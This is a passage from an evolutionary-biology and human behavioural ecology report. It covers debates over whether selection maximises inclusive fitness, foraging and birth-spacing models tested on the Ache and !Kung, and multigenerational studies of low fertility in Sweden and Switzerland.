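Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness is not something selection could maximise, because an individual does not control the help it receives and genes that raise the folk total do not always spread. Carriers that seldom express the gene rarely give help, but they also rarely get it from their relatives. The two effects shrink together, so double counting does not become negligible, as Fromhage and Jennions had suggested it would. Comparing what an individual does with what it might have done removes the error, but this gives Hamilton's inclusive fitness again, and Wild and West see no point in adding offspring only to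 subtract them.

### What remains disputed

Both sides expect the chooser to breed and the sibling-helping gene to die out, but they disagree about whether an organism can be said to maximise a single quantity and, if so, which one.

The objection about control is the weaker part of Wild and West's case. A shopkeeper can maximise profits without controlling the customers. Fromhage and Jennions had already made the general point that two individuals can both be causes of the same offspring. They see no contradiction in crediting that offspring to both, because nobody needs to add different individuals' totals together.

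They have a separate objection that the reply does not answer. Methods like Wild and West's measure the effect of one trait at a time against the population average, and the effects that have to be removed can differ from trait to trait. This matters a good deal for the claim that an organism behaves as though it were pursuing one quantity, although it hardly matters for predicting whether a trait will spread.

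The two approaches can also divide credit differently when effects are not additive. Suppose two animals each get a bonus only when they help each other. Wild and West's simplest method splits the credit for the bonus equally between actor and recipient. Fromhage and Jennions ask what would change if one animal switched to helping when the other was already helping, and credit the whole bonus to the switch.

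Fromhage and Jennions give an extreme hypothetical example of how much can depend on genetics. In each pair of siblings, if only one helps, the helper loses one offspring and the other gains ten, but if both help, their help achieves nothing. An individual whose sibling is not helping would gain ½ × 10 − 1 = 4 by helping. Yet a gene that always makes its carriers help dies out, because carriers get nothing from helping each other and only siblings without the gene benefit.

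The philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens had studied games of this kind, assuming that carriers always express the gene. They found that animals at equilibrium behave as though maximising another quantity, in which an individual weighs each option as if its partner would copy it with probability *r*. On that measure, helping scores −1 and not helping scores 0. But a gene that makes only the older sibling help can spread, because it avoids mutual help, and the population then moves towards the behaviour that maximises folk inclusive fitness. So the quantity that animals appear to maximise depends on which mutations arise, a kind of detail that the phenotypic gambit ignores. Fromhage and Jennions discuss this deadlock because many models assume genes that would produce one, but they do not claim that anyone has found one in nature.

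Behaviour also could not, even in principle, identify a single maximised quantity, because any option that maximises a total also maximises that total plus any constant the individual cannot affect.

### When selection lowers mean fitness

The dispute over helpers is part of an older dispute about whether selection maximises fitness at all. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2015) distinguishes four claims that biologists often conflate.

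| | Where evolution settles | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is stable if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of individuals | A population is stable if and only if every individual has the best feasible phenotype | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

The as-if reading needs at least one of the claims in the bottom row. Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four claims implies any of the others.

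The claims about mean fitness fail in very simple cases. Suppose unrelated animals meet in pairs, each animal would have two offspring if left alone, and offspring behave as their parents did. A helper has one fewer offspring and its partner has three more. If everyone helps, everyone has 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. An animal that accepts help without giving any has five, so non-helpers spread until nobody helps and everyone has two. Selection alone has then halved mean fitness, even though each animal is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A lone helper would have only one offspring.

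A common reading of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to rule this out. In 1930 Fisher stated that mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that comes from genes acting independently. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness apparently cannot fall.

On the modern interpretation, which the population geneticist George Price proposed in 1972, the theorem is true but describes only part of the change. It gives the change in mean fitness that would occur if each gene kept its present average effect. Suppose non-helpers rise from 10% to 20% of the population above. A non-helper always has one more offspring than a helper would in its place, so Fisher's part of the change is 0.1 × 1 = +0.1. But everyone also receives less help, and so has 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 fewer offspring. Mean fitness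 therefore falls from 3.8 to 3.6.

Some theorists attribute Fisher's part to natural selection and the rest to a changing environment. Birch rejects this because selection often causes the rest as well. Birch is surely right in this case, since help became scarce only because selection removed the helpers.

### Formal Darwinism and the sickle-cell gene

The biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to give the claims about individuals a firmer mathematical basis. It connects an equation for changes in gene frequency with the mathematics economists use to describe an agent choosing the best available option. Grafen proved, under certain assumptions, that if every individual has the best phenotype, then there is no "scope for selection" (no fitness differences for selection to act on) and no "potential for positive selection" (no feasible phenotype that selection would favour).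 He also proved the converse. His first version left out social behaviour, but a later one included it by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show where evolution leads, and the sickle-cell gene illustrates why. One copy of the gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. If everyone in a malarial region had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best phenotype, and Grafen's two conditions would hold. But on average a quarter of the next generation would have two copies and a quarter would have none. Selection would then change the gene's frequency until it reached an equilibrium where some people are still anaemic, others are unprotected, and Grafen's conditions fail.

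Grafen himself drew attention to such cases. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that it is technically difficult to prove in general that selection maximises inclusive fitness. They defend the idea as a practical framework without which studying social behaviour would be almost impossible.

Another defence is that populations may reach an optimum given enough time. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, each depending on genetic detail, before a final one where individuals do the best they can given what others do. For example, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move a population past the sickle-cell stop. But the right mutations have to occur before the environment changes, and there is no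 theoretical guarantee that they will.

Birch therefore gives up on universal principles and looks for conditional ones, which state when selection would produce the best phenotype. If biologists find a trait close to its optimum, they can ask whether those conditions held in its past. The fig wasps fit this approach well, since their sex ratios were closest to the optimum in the situations their species met most often. The phenotypic gambit is also still useful under this approach, as a source of hypotheses to check against the genetics.

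### Conflict between genes in one body

This report has so far treated an organism as having one set of interests. Okasha holds that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has this unity of purpose, meaning that its traits serve one overall goal. According to *How many ways can you die?*, he accepts that this unity sometimes breaks down, because some traits evolve neutrally or benefit something smaller than the organism, such as a gene.

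Meiotic drivers are the clearest example. When a parent has two versions of a gene, each normally gets into half of the parent's eggs or sperm, but a driver gets into more than half. Suppose a driver gets into 90% of a male's sperm and cuts his offspring from ten to eight. An ordinary gene would reach five of the ten on average, while the driver reaches 7.2 of the eight. The driver can spread even though the male has fewer offspring, so selection has favoured a trait that lowers the fitness of the organism that has it. Such traits are exceptions to both the past-cause and the as-if readings.

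Besides drivers, *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* lists other sources of trouble: transposable elements, which copy themselves into new places in the genome, and genes that pass through one sex only. A gene on a father's Y chromosome reaches his sons but never his daughters, so in principle it could spread by causing him to kill his daughters to feed his sons. Fromhage and Jennions mention this as a hypothetical case that nobody should expect to see.

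Their reason is that such behaviour harms most of the genome. In the example of the driver, a gene on another chromosome reaches four offspring instead of five, so selection favours any mutation there that disables the driver. The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", in which all the other genes benefit from suppressing one that spreads at their expense. Fromhage and Jennions expect the majority to prevail in the long run, which is why they think an organism can have something close to a single goal. But they accept that mutation can always produce new drivers, so the cycle of invasion and suppression may never end.

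## Food choice and birth spacing among hunter-gatherers

Hunter-gatherers provide the fairest test of the idea that people behave as though they were maximising fitness. If the idea holds for anyone, it should hold for them, because until recently most of them had neither contraception nor wages, and their ancestors faced many of the same everyday problems, such as which foods to collect and how soon to have another child.

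This is harder to test in people than in wasps, because researchers cannot work out how pursuing a monkey affects the number of grandchildren a hunter has. They therefore measure a more immediate proxy for fitness, such as energy, survival or mating success, as Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013) explain in *Human behavioral ecology*. Researchers also assume that the workings of the mind will not keep people from the behaviour that maximises fitness. This assumption, called the behavioural gambit, is the psychological counterpart of the phenotypic gambit.

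### The prey-choice model

A forager who comes across a food can stop for it or walk on. The prey-choice model, which anthropologists borrowed from the study of animals, assumes that foragers try to get as much energy per hour as they can. It divides their time into searching and handling, which covers everything after the encounter, from the chase to the butchering. According to the model, a forager should take a food if it yields more energy per hour of handling than they would average per hour of searching for and handling other foods.

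In symbols, suppose food *i* yields *e*ᵢ calories for *h*ᵢ hours of handling, and the forager meets λᵢ of them per hour of searching. The overall rate is

$$R = \frac{\sum \lambda_i e_i}{1 + \sum \lambda_i h_i}$$

and a further food *j* is worth adding only if *e*ⱼ/*h*ⱼ > *R*.

Suppose a hunter meets one wild pig in every ten hours of searching. A pig takes five hours to chase and butcher and yields 30,000 kilocalories. In the same ten hours he meets two troops of monkeys, each of which would take two hours and yield 3,000 kilocalories, or 1,500 per hour of chasing and butchering.

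| | Calories | Hours | Calories per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs common, hunter takes only pigs | 30,000 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Pigs common, hunter takes both | 36,000 | 19 | 1,895 |
| Pigs a third as common, hunter takes only pigs | 30,000 | 35 | 857 |
| Pigs a third as common, hunter takes both | 48,000 | 47 | 1,021 |

A hunter should ignore monkeys where pigs are common and hunt them where pigs are scarce, however many monkeys there are. Even with ten times as many monkeys in the first forest, he would get only 1,636 calories an hour if he chased them all. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones use this result in *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution* to explain why the Alyawarra of central Australia stopped collecting seeds that had once been an important food and were still plentiful.

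### What Ache foragers take

The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. When Kristen Hawkes, Kim Hill and their colleagues studied them in the early 1980s, the Ache lived mainly at a mission settlement with farmland, but still spent about a quarter of their days on foraging trips. On these trips they ate what they found in the forest and brought nothing back to sell.

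In the first study, all 16 foods that the Ache took gave more calories per hour of handling than foraging gave overall. Hill, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers*, repeated the test on nine later trips, weighing the food and timing the work. Men averaged about 1,340 calories per hour of foraging. Once found, deer gave 15,398 calories per hour of handling, white-lipped peccaries (a kind of wild pig) gave 5,323, and capuchin monkeys gave 1,370, just above the men's average. Of the 26 foods measured, only bamboo larvae, at 936, fell below the overall rate.

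This test is easier to pass than it looks, though Hill and colleagues call the result impressive. The overall rate includes searching time and the rates for single foods do not, so the foods people take must exceed the overall rate on average, whatever rule people use to choose them. If foragers spend half their time searching, their average hour of handling yields twice the overall rate. A harder test would measure the returns from foods people leave. The Ache ignore hundreds of edible fruits, insects and birds. Hill and colleagues expect that these would give very poor returns, which is plausible, but they did not measure them.

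Changes in behaviour are better evidence. Men hunting with shotguns, which raised their overall return, ignored the monkeys and small birds that men with bows pursued. Armadillos in burrows offer a similar test, because they are thin early in the wet season and fat at the end of it. If their body fat is assumed to rise from 0.5% to 20%, digging one out yields 1,220 calories an hour in the early months and 3,948 later. Men's overall return was 1,619 calories an hour from October to December and 1,118 from January to July, so to get the highest return they should ignore burrows in the first period and dig in the second. They passed by 11 of 13 occupied burrows between October and December, but from January to April they dug out 30 armadillos and passed by five.

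The men said that early-season armadillos were not fat enough to be worth the trouble. They were judging by fat, a proxy for energy, and made much the same choices as an energy maximiser would.

Data from the Ache and other groups also generally favoured the foraging model over the view, which many anthropologists held, that hunter-gatherers have few needs and stop work once they have met them. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, derived conflicting predictions from the two and compared them with the data. Good Ache hunters, for example, hunt for more hours a day than poor ones, although they would reach any fixed target sooner.

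### The palms that men walk past

The model's largest failure concerns a palm tree whose trunk contains starchy fibre. The fibre yields 3,219 calories per hour of handling, or 2,246 if the forager also does some optional processing. Both figures are well above 1,340 calories per hour, so by the model's rule a man who comes across a good palm should stop to harvest it. The forest has about 300 of these palms per square kilometre. A walker passes within 15 metres of one every two minutes or so, and about one in four has good fibre.

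From these figures Hill and colleagues calculated that a man who exploited only palms would get about 2,630 calories an hour. Men hunt for about seven hours a day at roughly half that rate, so they give up some 9,000 calories daily. Women, who gather, also got more calories an hour than men on days when the camp did not move, averaging 2,804, though that figure comes from only 12 days of observation.

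This error is much more serious than a slightly wrong sex ratio in a fig. As Hill and colleagues point out, it also undermines the earlier successes. If men ignore a high-return food, their overall rate is lower than it could be, which makes it worth taking foods that a true maximiser would skip. A man who averages 1,340 calories an hour gains by taking monkeys at 1,370, but he would do better to skip them if he could be getting 2,630.

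### Meat, fat and showing off

Hill and colleagues responded by changing how the model values food. Meat supplies protein and fat, so a calorie of meat may add more to fitness than a calorie of starch. It would have to be worth about twice as much to explain the hunting. In Central Africa, Pygmy hunters traded meat to farmers for more than four times as many calories of starch, so Hill and colleagues tried counting foods rich in protein or fat at four times their calories. Hunting then yields the equivalent of over 5,000 calories an hour, far more than palms. With this weighting, the model includes all 26 foods in the diet, even bamboo larvae, which are 26% fat. Honey is still worth a hunter's time, since the most common kind yields over 20,000 calories an hour.

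Hill and colleagues took the factor of four from a Central African market rather than fitting it to the Ache, which counts in its favour. But a market price reflects what each side had plenty of, and may have little to do with reproduction. They stress that data that inspired an explanation cannot also support it, and that the true factor need not be four.

The new currency also makes a new wrong prediction. Ache men collected 78% of the palm shoots, the tree's edible growing tips. Collecting shoots yields men 2,356 calories an hour and women 1,584. In plain calories this division makes sense, since shoots yield more than men's average hourly return but less than women can get from other plants. But if hunting is worth over 5,000 an hour in the new currency, men should leave the shoots too, and should hardly ever gather when they can hunt.

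Hill and colleagues tested several explanations for why men gather at all. As the model predicts, poor hunters collected more plant food than good ones (624 calories a day against 246, in 12 matched pairs). But all the men gathered, mostly after reaching camp in the late afternoon. They didn't gather more on days when they had plenty of meat, or on days when they had little. Hunting was about as productive in the last two hours of daylight (1,532 calories an hour) as it was earlier (1,522). After five years of work, Hill and colleagues had no convincing explanation, but they suspected that men head back early because they fear a night in the forest without fire, and then gather what is near the camp.

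Hawkes came to prefer a different currency. An Ache consumer got about three-quarters of his or her calories from food that somebody outside the immediate family had acquired, and a hunter's own wife and children received no special share of his catch. Hunting therefore looked like a poor way to feed a family. On her "show-off" hypothesis, men go after large, unpredictable prizes that everyone shares because generosity with them brings mating opportunities. In a model using Ache figures, showing off was the best strategy for men, while figures closer to those of the !Kung of southern Africa, whose hunters succeed less often, led to more provisioning. (The exclamation mark stands for a click.)

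Other members of the Ache project disagreed, and the argument went on for decades. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* describes one side as treating hunting as a signal and the other as insisting that hunting is worthwhile once researchers properly count the meat and the favours hunters get in return for sharing it. Both sides assume that hunters typically maximise their own fitness, or perhaps their family's or group's, so a win for either side would not refute that assumption.

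A simpler possibility is that men hunt because they like meat, fat and the esteem of their neighbours. Selection could have produced these tastes without making men good at comparing the value of peccaries and palms. This would explain why men neglect palms, but it does not predict how many calories they will give up for a peccary, so it is harder to refute than the model it replaces.

Energy models still predict hunting behaviour well. *Benefits of Grouping and Cooperative Hunting Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers* describes a later computer simulation of Ache foraging that closely matched the size and species mix of real daily catches and how hunters spent their time.

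### Four years between !Kung births

!Kung women who foraged around Dobe, in north-western Botswana, had a child about every four years, and women past childbearing had had an average of 4.7 children. More frequent births would not necessarily have increased their fitness. The ornithologist David Lack had shown that birds that lay the most eggs don't always raise the most young, because each chick gets less food. In 1978 Richard Sibly and Nicholas Blurton Jones, an ethologist who had trained at Oxford, where Lack's influence was strong, applied the same reasoning to the !Kung.

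Blurton Jones and Sibly modelled the weight that a !Kung mother had to carry at different birth intervals. Mothers carried their children on foraging trips until about the age of four, so a woman who gave birth every two years would usually have two children to carry, rather than the one she would have with four-year intervals. The anthropologist Richard Lee had already calculated the weight of the children for different intervals. Blurton Jones and Sibly added the food that a mother had to bring home for her children and herself, with an allowance for breastfeeding. They expected more of the children to die when intervals were short, because the mother had a heavier load and more children to feed.

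Invented figures for a woman with 20 fertile years show how such a trade-off can produce a best interval:

| Years between births | Births | Share surviving | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 48% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 75% | 3.0 |

With the real loads, the model put the best interval at about four years, which matched the observed interval. This match gives the model only limited support, because Blurton Jones and Sibly built it to explain an interval they already knew. The riskier prediction was that children born close together would be more likely to die, by enough to cancel out the extra births. Blurton Jones tested this in 1986 on the women's reproductive histories and found that short intervals reduced survival sharply enough to make the usual interval about the best one.

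A comparison with the Hadza of northern Tanzania provided another test of the approach. Hadza children aged five to ten can collect 200 to 600 calories an hour and supply perhaps a third to a half of their own needs. !Kung children seldom forage, since they easily get lost in a flat, featureless landscape and tire on the long walks to the nut groves. Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell argue in *The global process and local ecology* that a Hadza mother can therefore provide less for each older child without endangering it, and should have more children. As predicted, Hadza women averaged 6.2 births, compared with 4.7 for !Kung women. But with only two peoples compared, any other difference between them could explain the result, and Blurton Jones and colleagues acknowledge that other biological explanations are important, including some that involve contact with neighbouring peoples.

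None of this requires women to want as many descendants as possible. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who gives birth to one child after another "has a permanent backache". Ache women were warned instead that a new baby would leave too little milk for the older child. Sterelny makes the same point: !Kung women plan to have well-fed and well-behaved children, and achieving that tends to raise fitness where they live. If the birth-spacing model is right, it supports the as-if reading but not the motive reading.

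### No optimum in later data

Hill and Magdalena Hurtado looked for the same trade-off among the Ache. They adjusted for the mother's age and weight, and for whether the previous infant had died early. The last adjustment matters because a mother who stops breastfeeding can conceive again sooner, so a death can cause a short interval as well as result from one. Shorter intervals did go with more deaths, but the effect was much too weak to explain the spacing they observed. By their figures, Ache women would have had more surviving children if they had spaced births much closer together.

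Halving the interval between births doubles the number of births, so a mother raises more children unless their chance of survival falls by half or more. In the invented example, if 50% of children survived at two-year intervals instead of 30%, the mother would raise five instead of three, and she would raise fewer than five by waiting four years between births.

Hill and Hurtado suggested that close births must also reduce fitness in some way other than through child deaths. This is reasonable. When researchers add chicks to kestrel nests, for example, the parents raise more young that season but are more likely to die afterwards, so they leave fewer offspring in the long run. But until someone measures the further loss from close births, assuming it is just large enough to make the observed interval optimal does not explain the interval.

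The !Kung result also looks less secure than it did. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that studies comparing women's total number of births with their children's survival have so far found no trade-off between the two in hunter-gatherers, even among the !Kung. These studies may be compatible with those of birth spacing, because a closely following birth can harm a child by ending its breastfeeding, while having many siblings may bring benefits, such as help with childcare, that offset the costs. But the claim that women maximise fitness requires the number of surviving children to fall when births become too frequent, and the later studies found no sign that it did.

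Researchers then turned to present and historical farming populations, where larger samples are available. Children in larger families died more often, but only one study found that women with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In the other studies, each extra birth still increased the number of surviving children, though by less and less.

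These figures are subject to two opposing biases. Parents with more resources can have more children and also care for them better, so the averages may hide a trade-off that exists within each family. But parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, which makes large families look more dangerous to children than they are. Ornithologists can avoid both problems by moving chicks between nests, an experiment that can't be done with children. Even so, the hidden effect would have to be large for the steady rise in these figures to conceal a peak at the family sizes people actually have.

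Parents may also have little control over whether their children survive. Where infections, famine and violence kill many children whatever their parents do, having fewer does not protect the others. In surveys from across Africa, Lawson and colleagues estimated that the trade-off between the number of children and their survival was relatively stronger where child mortality was lower, as this explanation predicts. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that this trade-off shaped human reproductive physiology, including single births and the suppression of ovulation by breastfeeding, but explains only a modest part of why some women in such societies have more children than others. Their conclusion is consistent with the past-cause reading but not with much of the as-if reading.

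Even a clear peak at one birth interval would not show whether that interval was best for the mother or the infant. Haig (2014), in *Interbirth intervals*, uses inclusive fitness models to show that selection on an infant's genes generally favours a longer interval than selection on its mother's genes. A mother is equally related to both children, but an infant is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so it loses more when a new baby arrives too soon. If infants can delay the next conception by nursing more, the observed interval may be a compromise that is best for neither.

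### Symons's objection

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons rejects the whole approach of counting children. He agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that behaviour can raise reproduction without being an adaptation, and concludes that family sizes are poor evidence about the mind. People who step out of the way of trucks surely have more children than people who don't, but no one would study human vision by comparing the two groups' family sizes.

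The correlation can even be negative for a beneficial trait. If fever helps to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still leave fewer children, because they were the sickest to begin with. A study of Tibetan families found that marriages of one woman to several men promote fitness in some circumstances, and linked this to a human disposition to learn adaptively. Symons also doubts that anyone would have concluded that humans lack this disposition if the marriages had been found to lower fitness.

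Symons objects most to how researchers respond when a prediction of fitness maximisation fails. Among the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest in Central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked, which badly damaged their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back to get half a day's supply of tobacco and cannabis. Symons expects researchers who count offspring to look for some hidden benefit, whereas he would study how the drugs act on the brain. He also suggests that researchers may learn more about human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from hunter-gatherer diets.

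Symons is right that the number of children people have cannot show how their minds work. But the as-if reading is a claim about behaviour, so measuring behaviour is the obvious way to test it. His objection is also much stronger against studies of births than against studies of food, because the prey-choice model predicts particular decisions. The armadillo result shows that Ache hunters respond to the condition of the prey, which a general liking for armadillo would not explain, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

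Behavioural ecologists reply that Symons expects the wrong thing from their models. Winterhalder (2002), in *Behavioral and Other Human Ecologies*, defends starting with simple models because they give testable predictions, and adding complications only when results show they are needed. Foraging research began by counting calories, then added other nutrients, and then allowed men and women to value foods differently. On this view, the trouble with the palms is a normal step in research. Blurton Jones and colleagues add that each test is of one model with its own simplifications, so a failed test does not refute the whole approach. They would judge an approach over the long run by how many of its hypotheses survive.

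### Whether a new currency rescues the model

This reply is fair about individual models, but it leaves the general claim open to Pierce and Ollason's objection that researchers can always revise a model until it fits. Here they can choose between calories, protein, mates and unmeasured drawbacks after seeing what people do. They can also adjust the period over which people are supposed to maximise. Ache men would rather meet peccaries than an armadillo above ground, although the armadillo gives over three times as many calories per hour of handling. This preference makes sense only if calories are counted over a longer period, because handling the armadillo takes just 12 minutes and the man must then search again.

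A new currency can still be an improvement if researchers fix its value independently and then use it to predict something they haven't yet seen. Counting meat at four times its calories nearly meets this standard. It implies that men should give up hunting wherever plants yield more than four times as many calories per hour, which fieldworkers elsewhere could check, although it already fits the palm shoots poorly. The show-off hypothesis can also be tested, because it implies that men's choices should change with the chance of a large catch and the number of people watching.

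The explanation that close births do some unmeasured harm is weaker. To turn it into a prediction, researchers would have to estimate the harm of a short interval from mothers' health and later survival, use that estimate to work out the best interval, and only then look at the actual spacing of births.

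## Small families in rich societies

Birth rates in rich countries have fallen to the lowest levels on record, even though parents there have plenty of food and can expect nearly all their children to survive. If people behaved as though they were maximising fitness, these parents would have a great many children, and the richest would have the most.

In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) found that people in modern urban societies with more wealth, more success and higher test scores tended to have fewer children, and called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". Sociobiology was then the usual name for the evolutionary study of social behaviour, and sociobiologists assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their share of the next generation's genes. The exceptions to Vining's finding were people who had their children between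 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising birth rates, and these were the people sociobiologists most often cited.

People of higher status used to have more children. *Selection and evolutionary growth in pre-industrial Germany* (Ohler, 2026) covers about 10,000 couples who married before 1850 in Wittgenstein, a rural part of western Germany. High-status couples had one or two more surviving children than low-status couples, mainly because the women married younger.

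That link weakened or reversed with the demographic transition, in which a developing country's death rate falls, its population grows quickly, and its birth rate then falls too. Fertility is usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if the birth rate at each age stayed as it is this year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate it was no higher than 2.19 in 2026. That would be just under the roughly 2.20 needed to keep the world's population stable.

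South Korea's fertility rate is far below the level that would keep its population stable. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.8 children per woman for 2025, and 0.63 for Seoul. At 0.8, a hundred women have 80 children, about 40 of them girls, and at the same rate those girls will have 32 children. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that the rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, which is still less than half the stable level.

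Vining's puzzle is why prosperous societies have so few children, and why the better-off within them have fewer than the rest. The gap between richer and poorer people may be shrinking. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report in an abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Thailand's fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01. If poorer women are increasingly having small families too, the gap narrows, but small families become harder to see as a peculiarity of the rich.

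### Why people might have fewer children

People with small families might still be maximising fitness if they leave more descendants in the long run. Suppose a couple can raise either four children who have one child each, or two children with a better start in life who have three each. The smaller family produces six grandchildren instead of four. Several theorists have argued that something like this happens over more generations, because a family that divides its wealth among many children risks sinking down the social scale, and poor families may die out in the next crisis. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that researchers who modelled late-breeding families with few children against early-breeding families with many found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which the small families did better.

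The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan thinks instead that people's evolved motives no longer lead them to maximise fitness. He argues that selection gave people a drive to seek wealth and status, and to limit births when more children would get in the way, because until recently these advantages closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, but nearly all children survive and few adults are too poor to have children. Parents therefore keep spending to secure wealth and status, even though these no longer lead to more grandchildren.

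A third explanation is that people learn small-family habits from others. Prestigious jobs take years of study and work, so the people who get them tend to have few children. These people are also unusually visible, and others are inclined to copy successful people. Someone who copies the ambitions of a teacher or manager may end up with a similarly small family without having decided on its size. Lesley Newson and colleagues add that relatives probably encourage each other to have children slightly more than friends do. As people move away for school and work, they spend less time with relatives and hear less of this encouragement.

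Contraception separates sex from births. If selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for babies, but no strong views on family size, cheap contraception would let them have sex with fewer births, much as saccharin lets them taste sweetness without calories. This is surely part of the explanation, but it accounts better for how people limit births than for why they want to. Colleran points out that withdrawal, which needs no technology, was critical in many countries' fertility declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't.

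These explanations are compatible, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Kaplan's could explain why the first educated families had fewer children, copying could explain why everyone else followed, and contraception made it easier for all of them. But only the first explanation predicts that people who have few children will eventually have more descendants than people who have many.

### Four generations in Uppsala

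Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this prediction with Swedish records. They followed 13,672 people, 96% of everyone born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and traced their children, grandchildren and later descendants through national registers to the end of 2009. They also knew how many siblings each person had grown up with. The cohort's parents had an average of 3.2 children, and the cohort members had an average of 1.7.

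By 2009 the descendants ranged from pensioners to newborn babies, so simply counting them would have been misleading. Goodman and colleagues instead estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, given his or her age, sex and existing children, if Swedish birth and death rates stayed as they were in 2009. They multiplied each figure by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results:

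$$W = \sum_i r_i v_i$$

where *r*ᵢ is the relatedness of descendant *i* and *v*ᵢ is the expected number of further children. Suppose a woman born in 1920 has a daughter of 62, two grandchildren who can each expect 1.6 more children, and a newborn great-grandchild who can expect 1.9. Her estimated fitness is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 3.2 + ⅛ × 1.9 ≈ 1.04.

People who grew up in families of one or two children did better than those from families of seven or more. Their school marks were 0.33 standard deviations higher and their incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, and the difference in university entry was 0.96 on a comparable scale. These figures allow for the parents' social position, which mattered even more. The advantages carried over to the next two generations but faded. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in the cohort's own education and 0.3% of the variation in their grandchildren's.

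Well-off families gained the most from having few children. One possible reason, which Goodman and colleagues take from the sociologist Douglas Downey, is that the state pays for every child's basic schooling, while the private lessons that richer parents can add have to be divided among their children.

Goodman and colleagues found that cohort members from small families did not have more grandchildren than others, and that their children and grandchildren were no more likely to survive or marry. Children in the largest families were more likely to die young, but people born into families of seven or more children still had an estimated fitness 0.12 standard deviations above that of people from families of one or two. Estimated fitness also rose in a straight line with the number of children cohort members had themselves, without peaking at a moderate family size or levelling off among the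 largest families.

The Swedish study is strong evidence against the idea that small families lead to more descendants in later generations, but it has limitations. Family size was not randomly assigned, and people from large families may inherit a preference for large families, which would hide some of the harm that having many siblings does to their reproduction. As with the farming families, though, the hidden harm would have to be very large to overturn the result. A more serious limitation is that Sweden had no famine or collapse in these years, and the estimate assumes that none will follow. If wealth protects a family line mainly in disasters, the study could not have detected that benefit.

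The cohort also had most of its children in the 1940s and 1950s, within the period that Vining considered exceptional. As he would have expected, people born into higher-status families had more children, largely because fewer of the men were childless. The study is therefore little help in explaining why better-off people have fewer children elsewhere. It does fit Kaplan's account closely, since children from small families got more education and income, but their parents had no extra grandchildren. However, children would benefit just as much at school if their parents had stopped at two because their neighbours did, or because they had contraception.

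Symons dismissed this sort of research as uninformative about the mind. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, reply that evolutionary psychologists need it more than anyone, because they often assume that modern behaviour is mismatched to modern conditions and can only check this by finding out whether the behaviour lowers people's fitness.

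### Ten generations in two Swiss parishes

Four generations may be too few. In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) used church records from two parishes in the Swiss canton of Glarus to trace descent over about ten generations. They estimated what share of the parish's genes in 1990 came from each of 2,230 people born before 1735. They halved a person's expected contribution at every step down the family tree, added up all the lines of descent, and divided by the parish's population.

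| What researchers count | Variation explained in Uppsala | Variation explained in Glarus |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 71% | 28% |
| Grandchildren | 94% | 57% |

Counts of children and grandchildren predict less over ten generations, as expected, because luck and migration have more time to affect the outcome. Of the people for whom Young and colleagues made an estimate, 73% had contributed nothing to the parish's population in 1990, though some of their lines presumably survive elsewhere, since many descendants had moved away. The Uppsala figures also overstate how well the number of grandchildren predicts later descendants, because the grandchildren's own expected children make up much of the total being predicted.

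A count of children can be a poor predictor without being a biased one. If large families did badly later, each child from a large family should have contributed less to later generations than each child from a small one. In Glarus, each child from a large family contributed slightly more. Young and colleagues suggest that siblings may have helped one another or that large families may have had better-off parents. Life in Glarus was harsh, and about a quarter of the people in the records died by the age of five, so the result partly answers the worry that the Swedish data came from a century when life was easy.

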